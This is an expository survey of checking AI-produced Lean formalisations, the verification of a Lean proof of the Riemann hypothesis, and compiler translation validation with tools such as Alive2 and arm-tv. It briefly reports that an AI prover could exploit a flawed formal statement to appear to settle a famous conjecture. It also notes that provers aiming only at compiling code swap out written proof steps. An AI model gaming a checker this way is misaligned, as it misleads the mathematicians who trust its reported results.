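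The third question is necessary because a Lean project can change the meaning of names and symbols, or add axioms, before its main theorem. A reader who looks only at that theorem may misread it. Comparator guards against this because the user supplies the statement. But it would not have helped with Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture, where the error was in the statement itself. Independent and verified checkers address the fourth question.

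### How often statements and papers differ

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code by Buzzard's count. In about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, without restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who replied to Buzzard's post, believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same defect.

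OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were unfinished. He saw no reason to expect the other projects to fail his four tests, but for many of them nobody had yet done all four. The 13% therefore counts only the most obvious mismatches, where the code states a different result altogether. It doesn't measure how many of the remaining statements contain an error like the one in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem.

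Translations of whole books have gone worse. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) lists among the year's milestones a project in which Meta researchers used AI to translate large parts of 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translation and disagreed sharply with Meta's account. Jack McCarthy checked statements from a book in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and found a fatal error in every statement he checked. Brian Nugent found that, in algebraic geometry, the project had proved only what was already in Mathlib.

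The project did test the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems. Their approval evidently gave little assurance that the translations in these books were faithful. Lean's acceptance gave little assurance either, because it showed only that the translated statements had proofs.

A formal statement can also match the official wording of a problem and still miss what people cared about. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Comparing the Lean code with the official wording can't resolve this dispute, which is about whether the wording captured the intended problem.

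### The theorem and the written argument

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's theorem is that a solution can stop being smooth after a finite time ("blow up") when an outside force acts on the fluid. The company published a written proof and a Lean formalisation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean had not checked the written proof, though many readers might infer that it had.

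Suppose someone wants to show that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. A deliberately wrong proof uses the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. This factorisation gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

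This can happen whenever the AI's only goal is a Lean proof that compiles. The AI drafts a proof using the written argument as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. If a written step is wrong or hard to formalise, the AI has an incentive to replace it.

Bastounis and colleagues then compare two estimates in OpenAI's paper with the closest ones in the Lean code. The first concerns a function F on a plane that repeats in both directions. The paper solves an equation of the form Nφ = F, where N is the rate of change in a fixed direction, and bounds the solution φ in terms of F:

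- *Paper:* a bound on the first m derivatives of φ requires m + 4 derivatives of F.
- *Lean:* the same bound requires m + 5 derivatives of F.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. One can write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k, where k is a pair of whole numbers. Solving the equation multiplies each wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ. If F has s bounded derivatives, its wave of frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻ˢ. Each term in the sum for φ is therefore at most a constant times

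(1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − s)

With s = m + 4, the exponent is −3. The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. The paper's argument therefore proves its estimate. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent −4, which is also finite but requires another derivative, so the resulting estimate is weaker. The code still proves the final theorem.

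The second estimate belongs to a lemma that two solutions with the same data must be equal. It bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a region of size R. Write B for a measure of the difference between the two velocities in the region, A for a measure of how sharply that difference varies, and C for a constant. The two bounds are:

*Paper:* (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]

*Lean:* C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

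The final terms agree, but only the Lean bound contains A, and neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called the Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators, which requires an extra derivative, and A comes from that derivative.

These comparisons show that Lean's acceptance doesn't certify the paper line by line, but they don't show that the paper contains an error. Bastounis and colleagues expressly make no claim about whether the paper's argument is correct, and they agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Their word "mistranslation" suggests that the code isn't what OpenAI said it was, but OpenAI's description, which they quote, refers to formalisations of "the results presented in" the papers, and a result can be formalised without following its published proof.

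A reader who needs only the blow-up theorem can rely on the Lean proof, provided that its formal statement is right. But the Lean proof establishes the paper's estimate only with m + 5 derivatives, not m + 4. Anyone who wants to use the m + 4 version in new work, or to learn from the paper why the theorem is true, needs a human referee to check that estimate or a separate formal proof of it.

Some researchers now openly distinguish between checking a theorem and checking its written proof. A supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier--Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) reports that Lean has verified both parts of the main theorem. It adds that the formal proof differs from the written one at some steps, so it doesn't check the written proof.

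### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to read. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran a series of checks that day with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) records the results up to 22:05 UTC.

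Sutherland first compiled the library. All 175,187 of its files, or modules, had compiled without errors by 16:43, which confirmed that the published code was complete. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had repeated this by the next day and obtained the same exported proof, so the result didn't depend on Sutherland's machine. But code that compiles may still contain extra axioms or altered definitions.

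An audit checked which axioms were used to prove the Riemann hypothesis and four other theorems, one of which extends it to a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. All five depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. If Lean's report was accurate, this ruled out unfinished proofs marked `sorry`, private axioms and results taken from compiled code. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies. They matched byte for byte, so the proof didn't rely on a doctored Mathlib.

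Lean's kernel then replayed every module and had accepted all of them by about 18:17. This removed the need to assume that each theorem in the compiled files had passed the kernel when the files were built.

The earlier checks ran on files that Alpöge's code helped to produce, and malicious code could in principle have tampered with those files. The next checks therefore used an export, which contains only data. The export was 61.6 gigabytes (7.7 compressed) and contained 1,468,418 declarations.

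Checking the export did not show which theorem it proved. Volunteers had prepared a second, much smaller file, the *challenge*, which imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Its export was 351 megabytes. A statement-comparison tool looks up each theorem in the large file and tests whether its statement and the definitions behind it match those in the challenge. If Alpöge's library had redefined the zeta function under its usual name, the comparison would have failed.

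Two such tools, comparator and a new mode of con-leche (the checker with a soundness proof), did this independently. Con-leche confirmed all five theorems at 21:19. By then comparator had also matched the statements, but its kernels had not finished. After this step, a reader only had to read the challenge and the Mathlib definitions it uses, instead of searching 17 million lines for a trick that changed the theorem's meaning.

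Several checkers also examined the proofs. The table gives their results on the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | What it read | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | the export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | accepted |
| con-leche, newest version | the export | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | accepted |
| lean4lean | the compiled modules, one by one | finished about 21:55 | accepted |
| Lean's official kernel | the export | still running at 22:05 | no verdict yet |
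| con-leche and con-ron, as bundled with Lean 4.36.0 | the export | not given | declined |

Lean4lean at first failed to check five modules because their calculations exceeded its default step limit, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The official kernel had accepted the export by the following day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. These runs greatly reduced the need to trust any single checker.

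### Why two checkers declined

The two bundled checkers stopped with an exit code that means "unsupported", not "wrong". The proof used a *reflexive* datatype, in which an object can contain a function that returns objects of the same type. An example is a tree whose nodes have one branch for every natural number:

```
inductive BigTree where
  | leaf : BigTree
  | node : (Nat → BigTree) → BigTree
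```

A node can't list infinitely many branches, so it stores a function that returns the branch for each number. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 didn't support one of the proof's reflexive types, so they couldn't verify the proof, though they had found no fault in it. A sound checker has to stop at anything its rules don't cover, because skipping it could let a false proof through. Con-leche's developers had since added support, and the newest version accepted the same file. By the time of the joint statement, con-ron had accepted it too.

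The bundled lean4lean couldn't start because Alpöge had used Lean 4.33, whose core library it couldn't read. Sutherland built a lean4lean that could. Problems like these are common when a proof and its checkers come from different releases. Anyone who counts only acceptances and failures may mistake these problems for evidence against the proof.

### What remained to be trusted

The remaining link to human intentions was Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which Sutherland reprints and which takes only two lines. It covers every complex number s that meets three conditions:

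- The function `riemannZeta`, Mathlib's version of the zeta function, is zero at s.
- No natural number n gives s when one adds 1 to it and multiplies by −2. This excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on.
- s is not 1.

The definition states that the real part of every such number is 1 / 2. The hypothesis leaves out the negative even numbers, which are the known "trivial" zeros. In Lean, 1 / 2 would be 0 if it were a division of natural numbers, which rounds down. Here it is ½, because the real part of s is a real number and so the division is of real numbers.

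Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that Loeffler's first version of the formal Riemann hypothesis omitted the condition s ≠ 1. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but Lean's function needs a value there. Nobody had chosen that value deliberately; it resulted from earlier conventions such as 1/0 = 0. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if it happened to be 0, then s = 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be trivially false.

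After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the value is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is about 0.577. The first version was therefore harmless, but only by luck. They warned that an AI prover could exploit such an oversight and appear to settle a famous conjecture.

A reader still has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`, whose construction takes several steps and thousands of lines. Mathlib makes this easier by proving properties that identify the function. Only one function equals the series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s exceeds 1 and is complex differentiable at every complex number except 1. Once Lean has proved that `riemannZeta` has these properties, a reader can skip the construction and need only understand the properties, which any textbook on the subject contains.

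Loeffler, Stoll and others had also written and corrected the definition more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so whoever produced the proof had no influence on the statement. The classification of finite simple groups lacks this safeguard, because its definitions come from an AI-generated library.

The other remaining assumption is about Lean's logic. Con-leche's guarantee holds relative to set theory. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with the assumption that infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals exist. These cardinals are infinite sizes that can't be reached from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets. Bresolin and Mamino also prove that Lean's logic and this extended set theory have the same theorems within a large part of mathematics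 called second-order arithmetic.

If Lean has proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent, and one doesn't have to believe that such enormous sets exist. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers that a finite calculation could refute if it were false. Lean could carry out that calculation and prove the hypothesis false, which would contradict its earlier proof.

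People also still had to trust machines, but they could spread that trust over many of them. Sutherland published both exports with digital fingerprints so that others could check they had the same files. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads could build con-leche in two minutes and repeat its check in less than four.

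## Translation validation: checking each run of a compiler

A compiler's user doesn't have to write a specification, because the source program already defines what the output should do. *Translation validation* uses the source program as the specification. After every compilation, a separate tool, the *validator*, tries to prove that the output correctly implements that program.

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, proposed the method as an alternative to proving compilers correct. Such proofs are extremely difficult, and even a small change to the compiler means redoing the proof, which discourages improvements. A validator avoids this problem because it compares only input and output. They list five ingredients:

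- a common semantics, meaning one mathematical framework that describes the behaviour of both programs, even if they are in different languages
- a definition of correct implementation, called *refinement*
- a method for proving that one program refines another
- an analyzer that applies this method automatically and returns either a proof or a counterexample, a run in which the output misbehaves
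- a small checker for the analyzer's proofs

Users have to trust the semantics and the proof checker but not the analyzer. Pnueli and colleagues wanted the proof checker to be almost "verifiable by inspection".

They tried the method on a compiler that translates SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. One SIGNAL program reads a number, counts down from it to 1, and then reads the next number. Given 3 and 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The SIGNAL program produces each output in one step, but the C version takes several, such as testing whether a new number is due and reading it. The validator therefore compares the two programs only at one line near the end of the C loop, where the variables should have the same values as in SIGNAL.

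### Refinement and undefined behaviour

A compiler's output doesn't have to behave exactly like the source program, because the source often leaves the compiler a choice. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of C++, which doesn't fix the size of the type `int`. A compiler that uses 32 bits rules out other sizes that the language allows.

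A language may also leave the behaviour of an operation *undefined* for some inputs, which means that anything may happen. Write B(P, x) for the set of possible behaviours of a program P on input x. A target program T refines a source program S if

for every x: S has undefined behaviour on x, or B(T, x) ⊆ B(S, x)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". If the source has exactly one possible behaviour, the target must have the same one. If the source allows several, the target may drop some but not add any. If the source's behaviour is undefined, the target may do anything.

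If T refines S and U refines T, then U refines S, so a validator can check a compiler one stage at a time. Checking each stage also shows where an error arose.

Much recent work concerns LLVM, a compiler framework for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. It translates programs into an intermediate language, LLVM IR, and improves them in a series of *passes*. A *backend* then produces code for a particular processor. LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour says that the developers could have defined division by zero to give zero, but left it undefined because they weren't interested in the result.

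This makes refinement a one-way relation. *Alive2 Part 1*, an introduction to a validator for LLVM, compares the signed division x / y with a program that returns 8,888 if y is 0 and x / y otherwise. Replacing the division with the longer program is valid, but Alive2 rejects the reverse replacement with the counterexample y = 0 and the message "Source is more defined than target".

LLVM also has two milder kinds of undefined behaviour:

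- *Poison* marks the result of an invalid operation. It spreads through later arithmetic and does no further harm unless the program uses it in certain ways, such as to decide which branch to take.
- *Undef* stands for an arbitrary value that can differ each time the program reads it. If a is undef, a + a can be odd, but 2 × a cannot. A pass may therefore replace a + a with 2 × a, but not the other way round.

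Compilers use poison to record assumptions. An addition with the flag `nsw` ("no signed wrap") returns poison if the result doesn't fit in a signed integer of the operands' size. Alive2's documentation shows that a pass may remove this flag but generally may not add it.

### A valid shift and an invalid one

Compilers often replace division with a shift of binary digits, which is usually faster. *Translation validation for LLVM's RISC-V Backend* (Briles and Regehr, 2025) gives an example in which a right shift by 13 places replaces the division of an unsigned 32-bit number by 8,192.

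Since 8,192 is 2¹³, one can write any such number as

x = 8,192q + r, with 0 ≤ r < 8,192

The remainder r takes up the last 13 binary digits. The shift drops these digits and leaves q, which is also the result of the division, rounded down. For example, 20,000 is 2 × 8,192 + 3,616, and both operations give 2. The replacement is valid for every input, and Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!"

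For signed numbers, an arithmetic right shift by one place gives the same result as division by 2 unless the number is negative and odd. The shift copies the sign digit, so 6 becomes 3 and −6 becomes −3. But signed division rounds towards zero, while the shift rounds down. For −1, division gives 0, but the shift gives −1, because the computer stores −1 as a row of ones and the shift leaves that row unchanged.

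The replacement fails for every negative odd number. A compiler can correct it by adding 1 to negative numbers before the shift. The plain shift is valid if the source marks the division as "exact", a promise that there is no remainder. The source then returns poison for every odd number, so the target may return anything for those inputs.

A validator can find such errors with an *SMT solver*, which extends SAT solving to formulas about machine numbers, arrays and other objects. It asks the solver to find an exception to the claim that the programs agree:

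```
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (distinct (bvsdiv x (_ bv2 32))
                  (bvashr x (_ bv1 32))))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The first line introduces a 32-bit number x. The `assert` command requires x divided by 2 to differ from x shifted right by one place. The solver returns "satisfiable" and a counterexample, such as x = −1, which anyone can confirm by running both programs. For the division by 8,192, the corresponding formula is unsatisfiable, so no counterexample exists.

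For programs with undefined behaviour or several possible results, the question becomes:

Is there an x for which S is defined and T has a possible behaviour that S does not have?

Alive2 splits this check into smaller questions, such as whether the target can return poison when the source doesn't. This makes the solver's task easier and the error messages more specific. An example in Alive2's documentation wrongly simplifies a function on 3-bit numbers to −x. Alive2 reports the input −3 as a counterexample and lists the value of every instruction, ending with 0 for the source and 3 for the target.

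### Proved, refuted or undecided

A validator may prove refinement, refute it with a counterexample, or fail to do either. Better engineering can make undecided cases rarer but can't eliminate them for all programs.

To see why, take any program P that has no input or output. Let S run P and then return 0, and let T loop forever. Suppose the language treats endless loops as defined behaviour. If P never halts, S and T behave identically. If P halts, S returns 0 but T doesn't, so T does not refine S. A validator that always gave the right verdict could therefore determine whether each such program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

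Validators don't have to handle arbitrary pairs of programs, however. Pnueli and colleagues could construct their proofs automatically because the SIGNAL compiler always produced loops with the same structure.

For programs without loops or recursion, the question is decidable, because machine numbers have finitely many values. But a function with two 64-bit arguments has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and the solver may run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer. Anyone who wants a guarantee then has to reject the translation, while someone who is only looking for bugs can ignore the case.

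### Simulation relations

Loops are difficult because the solver can't examine an unlimited number of iterations one by one. A *simulation relation* reduces the task to a finite number of checks. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) defines it as a list of entries, each with a point in the source, a point in the target, and equations between their variables. The relation is correct if the two programs behave equivalently whenever they start from a listed pair of points and the equations for that pair hold.

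This is a simplified version of Necula's example:

```
Source                        Target

i = 0;                        i = 0; v = 3; h = g;
while (i < n) {               while (i < n) {
  a[i] = g * i + 3;             a[i] = v;
  i = i + 1;                    v = v + h;
}                               i = i + 1;
return i;                     }
                              return i;
```

The source multiplies in every round. The target instead keeps the next value in v and adds g, which it has copied to h. The important entry links the tops of the two loops. It requires that i, n and the contents of memory be the same in both programs, and that

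h = g and v = g × i + 3

Checking this entry takes three steps:

- When the programs first reach their loops, i is 0 and v is 3, so the equations hold.
- Both loops continue exactly if i < n, so they stop together and return the same value.
- In each round, both programs write the same value to a[i]. The new v is g × i + 3 + g, which equals g × (i + 1) + 3, so the equations hold for the next i.

By induction, the programs agree for every n.

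The argument assumes that writing to a[i] never changes g. This assumption could fail if i were outside the array and a[i] were stored at the same address as g. C leaves the behaviour of such writes undefined, so the optimisation is still a refinement. Necula notes that many C compilers make this assumption, and a validator has to make it too, or it would reject correct output.

A simulation relation is a witness that the compiler could supply. Necula considers this the most reliable way to obtain one, but he wanted to validate an existing compiler without changing it.

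### Necula's validator for GCC

GCC, the GNU C compiler, could write out its intermediate code after each of up to 13 passes. Necula's validator compared each version with the one before. It first expressed the effect of each jump-free stretch of code as a formula, which removed differences such as renamed variables or reordered independent instructions. It then guessed which branches in the two versions corresponded and tried to derive the equations of a simulation relation.

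The validator had 10,500 lines of code, about as many as a typical GCC pass. Necula ran it while compiling GCC itself, which had 5,909 functions and almost four million intermediate instructions, and the Linux kernel, with 2,627 functions and about a million instructions. For GCC, the results were:

| Optimisation | Branches not matched | Conditions not proved | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying branches | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.4 |
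| Computing repeated expressions only once | 1.5% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| Loop optimisations | 3.0% | 3.2% | 17.3 |
| Assigning variables to registers | 0% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Reordering instructions | 0% | 0.01% | 8.8 |

Validating a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. Necula treats the unmatched branches and unproved conditions as false alarms, where the validator failed to verify a correct translation. A function can contain many conditions, so even these small percentages led to false alarms in about 10% of functions for some optimisations.

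The validator didn't produce counterexamples, so a person had to examine each failure to find out whether the compiler or the validator was at fault. When tested on an older version of GCC with two known bugs, it detected both. For one of them, it also raised three false alarms about a program of only 100 lines. The experiment showed that validation could work on a real compiler, but the false alarms made it impractical for everyday use. The validator also didn't check GCC's parser or its final generation of machine code.

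### Alive2

In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) aimed for no false alarms. They considered it impractical to prove LLVM's 2.6 million lines of C++ correct. Their validator checks one function at a time, before and after a pass, and needs no changes to LLVM. It *unrolls* loops, replacing each with a fixed number of copies of its body, instead of constructing simulation relations.

LLVM's test suite already contained about 36,000 functions that tested optimisations of LLVM IR. These tests compared the output's text with an expected text, so they missed errors in the expected text. Alive2 found 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from faults in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, and 28 had been fixed by publication.

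One bug involved adding four 8-bit numbers a, b, c and d. The source added them in order, with the `nsw` flag on each addition. The optimised version computed a + c and b + d together, kept the flag, and added the results. Suppose a and c are 100 and b and d are −100. The source's running totals are 100, 0, 100 and 0. In the optimised version, a + c is 200, which doesn't fit into a signed 8-bit number, so the result is poison. Dropping the flag fixed the bug.

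Lopes and colleagues also validated the compilation of five programs, including the database SQLite and the compression tools bzip2 and gzip. They gave the solver at most a minute per question. Adding up their figures for functions that an optimisation had changed gives:

| Outcome | Function pairs |
|---|---|
| Proved, up to the loop bound | 5,364 |
| Refuted | 84 |
| Out of time or memory | 5,934 |
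| Unsupported feature | 12,840 |

Alive2 therefore reached a verdict on fewer than a quarter of them. Raising the time limit to five minutes per question increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

### What a bounded "correct" means

If Alive2 unrolls each loop k times and finds no error, it has established roughly this:

for every x: if S and T both finish on x within the bound k, then T refines S on x

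Alive2 ignores inputs on which either program needs more loop iterations than the bound allows. For example, suppose S counts from 0 up to a nonnegative number n and returns the final count, while T returns n directly, except that it returns 0 when n is 100. With a bound of 32, S doesn't finish for n = 100, so Alive2 would accept T. A large enough bound would expose the error.

For functions without loops, such as the division by 8,192, the bound makes no difference and the result covers every input. For functions with loops, the right bound depends on the optimisation. If a pass combines 32 rounds of a loop into one, the validator has to unroll the source loop at least 64 times to cover two rounds of the new loop. Larger bounds also cause more timeouts, so fewer proofs succeed.

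A bounded validator is unsound by the definitions above, because it accepts some wrong translations. Lopes and colleagues write that they "err on the side of soundness", but they mean that Alive2 should report only real bugs. A verdict of "correct" from Alive2 is therefore weaker evidence than a verdict of "incorrect", which comes with a counterexample.

Alive2's developers tested it on 36 randomly chosen bugs that other people had reported, and it found 29. Of the seven it missed, one involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support, and another appeared only after about 65,000 loop iterations. It missed the other five because it assumed that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, even if the program has passed their addresses to other code.

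A "correct" verdict also applies only to the number sizes in the code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) points out that Alive2 checks code at fixed sizes, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit numbers. Alive2 doesn't support optimisations that span several functions, so the verdict doesn't cover those either.

The trusted base includes Alive2's 23,000 lines of C++, LLVM's code for reading IR, and the SMT solver Z3. Alive2 has no small checker to confirm the solver's "unsatisfiable" answers, unlike the design of Pnueli and colleagues. Lopes and colleagues found six soundness bugs in Z3 while developing Alive2. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) also mentions a validator whose solver returned an unsound result during experiments.

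### Validating machine code with arm-tv

Alive2 doesn't check the backend, where LLVM has about a million more lines of code. Berger and colleagues built arm-tv to validate the backend for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processors in most smartphones. It works in four steps:

1. LLVM's backend translates a function from LLVM IR into ARM instructions.
2. arm-tv translates these instructions back into LLVM IR, which researchers call *lifting*.
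3. LLVM's own optimiser shortens the lifted code, which can have hundreds of instructions even for a tiny function.
4. An extended version of Alive2 checks that the result refines the original function.

Lifting has to preserve the exact behaviour of the ARM instructions. ARM's signed division returns 0 when the divisor is 0, whereas LLVM's is undefined. Translating ARM's division directly into LLVM's would introduce undefined behaviour, so the lifted code has to test for such cases first. arm-tv also puts an arbitrary value in every register that the function shouldn't rely on, so that the solver can look for values that cause an error.

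In one bug, the source program loaded a list of 16 bytes from memory, replaced the byte at position i, and stored the list again. The backend simplified this to writing a single byte i places after the start of the list. If i is 1,000, LLVM IR allows the 16 bytes to take any value but doesn't allow changes elsewhere in memory. The ARM code overwrote an unrelated byte, and an attacker who controlled i might have exploited this. The corrected code uses the remainder of i divided by 16, so 1,000 becomes 8 and the write stays within the list.

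By July 2025, Berger and colleagues had found 45 previously unknown bugs, and LLVM's developers had fixed 39 of them. Most of the bugs were in code that several backends share. The researchers found most of the 45 by running arm-tv on randomly generated or altered programs. They found none in the 87,738 functions of SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection of realistic programs. This is only limited evidence that LLVM compiles such programs correctly, because about 40% of the checks timed out. On LLVM's simpler test functions, 3.1% timed out.

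Briles and Regehr adapted the method to RISC-V, another family of processors, and found only one bug specific to it. They suggest that arm-tv had already caught most of the easier bugs in the shared code. The new bug affected a function that counts the zeros at the end of a 7-bit number and returns 0 if the number is 0. For 8-bit numbers, the compiler correctly kept only the last three binary digits of the count by combining it with 7, or 111 in binary. For 7-bit numbers, it used 6, or 110, which erases the last digit, so the compiled code returned 0 for the binary number 10, which ends in one zero.

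Using LLVM's optimiser in the third step adds a large amount of code to the trusted base. Berger and colleagues tried to avoid this in an earlier version by using their own optimiser, but it was weaker and made arm-tv more complicated. The optimiser caused a few of the reported failures. Berger and colleagues had hoped to let developers of safety-critical software check that a new LLVM version hadn't introduced errors into their programs, a goal they describe as "not yet fully realized".

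### When the language's definition is at fault

A validator also depends on a precise definition of both languages. LLVM's reference manual defines LLVM IR in English, and Foad (2021), in *urem instruction*, noted that it didn't explicitly state that unsigned division rounds down. The proof about dividing by 8,192 depends on that rounding. Everyone agreed on the intended meaning in this case, but other gaps caused errors.

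The manual was vague about poison in the `select` instruction, which returns one of two values depending on a condition. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible interpretations and found that different parts of LLVM used different ones. As a result, LLVM compiled some programs incorrectly. For example, it replaced "if x then y, else false" with "x and y". If x is false and y is poison, the original returns false, but the replacement returns poison.

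Sometimes no available definition is consistent with everything the compiler does. Computers can store the special floating-point value NaN ("not a number") as several bit patterns. LLVM's developers disagreed about whether converting a NaN to an integer should preserve its bit pattern. Either answer would have made some existing optimisations incorrect.

The validator's interpretation of the language can also be wrong. Lopes and colleagues reported that several optimisations of an instruction that rearranges lists were incorrect, but after discussion LLVM's developers settled on a definition that differed from Alive2's. Their work led to eight corrections to LLVM's reference manual.

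No manual can list every case. A 2025 proposal, *Clarify semantics for sdiv poison -1*, concerned dividing poison by −1. Dividing the smallest signed number by −1 is undefined because the result is too large. Poison could stand for that number, so dividing poison by −1 is undefined too. Lopes replied that this already followed from the general rule, adding, "There are hundreds of cases." LLVM IR is also still being revised. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) cites a June 2026 paper by Lopes and others on removing undef from the language.

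A similar gap led Berger and colleagues to change arm-tv. A function took a one-bit argument, which the caller had to extend to 32 bits to fill a register. One mode of the ARM backend assumed that the caller copied the bit into all 32 places, so that 1 arrived as −1. Another mode, like arm-tv, assumed that the caller first added seven zeros, so that 1 arrived unchanged. When arm-tv reported the first mode as faulty, LLVM's developers decided that this mode was right, so the other mode and arm-tv had to change. A formal proof that arm-tv was sound would not have exposed the mistake if it had relied on the same interpretation of the rules.

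## Verified validators and verified compilers compared

Approval from an unverified validator is evidence that a translation is correct, but not proof. The validator is itself a complex program, and it can miss a compiler bug if it has a matching one. Validators are also hard to test, as Tristan and Leroy pointed out in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators* (2008). Any working compiler produces plenty of correct translations that a validator should accept, but it is hard to assemble a good set of subtly wrong ones that it should reject.

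### Proving the validator instead of the compiler

Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Xavier Leroy proved their validators correct in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. Write V(S, T) = true if the validator V accepts the source program S and the target program T. The theorem to prove is:

for every S and T: if V(S, T) = true, then T refines S

A compiler pass can then run any untrusted transformation on S, return the result T if V accepts the pair, and stop with an error otherwise. The theorem applies to this pass without further proof.

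With a verified validator, programmers can write the transformation in any language, change it without touching the proof, and use heuristics that occasionally produce wrong code. One validator can also serve several optimisations.

Tristan and Leroy's version of refinement covered only source programs that finish without an error, and required the target program to finish with the same result. It therefore guaranteed nothing about programs meant to run forever, such as many controllers. Tristan and Leroy planned to extend the proofs to such programs.

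### Reordering instructions

Their case study was instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. For example:

```
Before                 After

t = load(p)            t = load(p)
u = t + 1              v = a * b
v = a * b              u = t + 1
```

Loading from memory is slow, and the new order gives the processor a multiplication to do in the meantime. The validator runs both versions on symbols instead of numbers. Write a₀, b₀ and p₀ for the initial values of the variables and m₀ for the initial contents of memory. Both versions end with

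t = load(m₀, p₀), u = load(m₀, p₀) + 1, v = a₀ × b₀

The expressions are identical, so both versions compute the same values for every input. If the last instruction had been t = a * b, moving it up would have changed u to a₀ × b₀ + 1, and the validator would have rejected the reordering.

Besides comparing final values, the validator lists the operations in each version and checks that the new version contains none that the old one lacked. Without this check, it could accept replacing x = 1 with x = x / 0 followed by x = 1, which leaves the same value in x but crashes.

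This is enough for *list scheduling*, which never moves an instruction past a branch. *Trace scheduling* can move instructions past branches, and then has to add copies of them on other paths. To validate it, Tristan and Leroy converted each function into a set of trees showing the possible paths through the code. They left the conversion program unverified, but wrote a second validator to check its output and proved that validator correct.

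The work took one person-year and about 11,000 lines of Coq, two thirds of them proofs. Tristan and Leroy believed that proving the schedulers correct would have been much harder, though they hadn't tried. The validator works directly with what the code computes, which is easier to relate to a definition of the language than a scheduler's rules about which instructions it may reorder.

On a test suite of about a dozen programs, the validators accepted every schedule. They also caught the errors the researchers planted and exposed a real bug in the trace scheduler. Validation usually took between 0.65 and 3.6 times as long as scheduling, but about ten times as long for an implementation of AES encryption. One possible cause is that expressions can grow exponentially. After r₁ = r₀ + r₀, r₂ = r₁ + r₁ and so on up to r₃₀, the full expression for r₃₀ contains r₀ more than a billion times.

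Tristan and Leroy built the validators for CompCert, Leroy's verified C compiler, but no official release ever included them, according to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022). A variant called CompCert-KVX later gained a scheduling validator that avoids the exponential growth by storing each distinct expression only once and comparing expressions by their memory addresses. This is much faster, but users also have to trust how the validator handles these addresses.

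### What CompCert proves and what it checks

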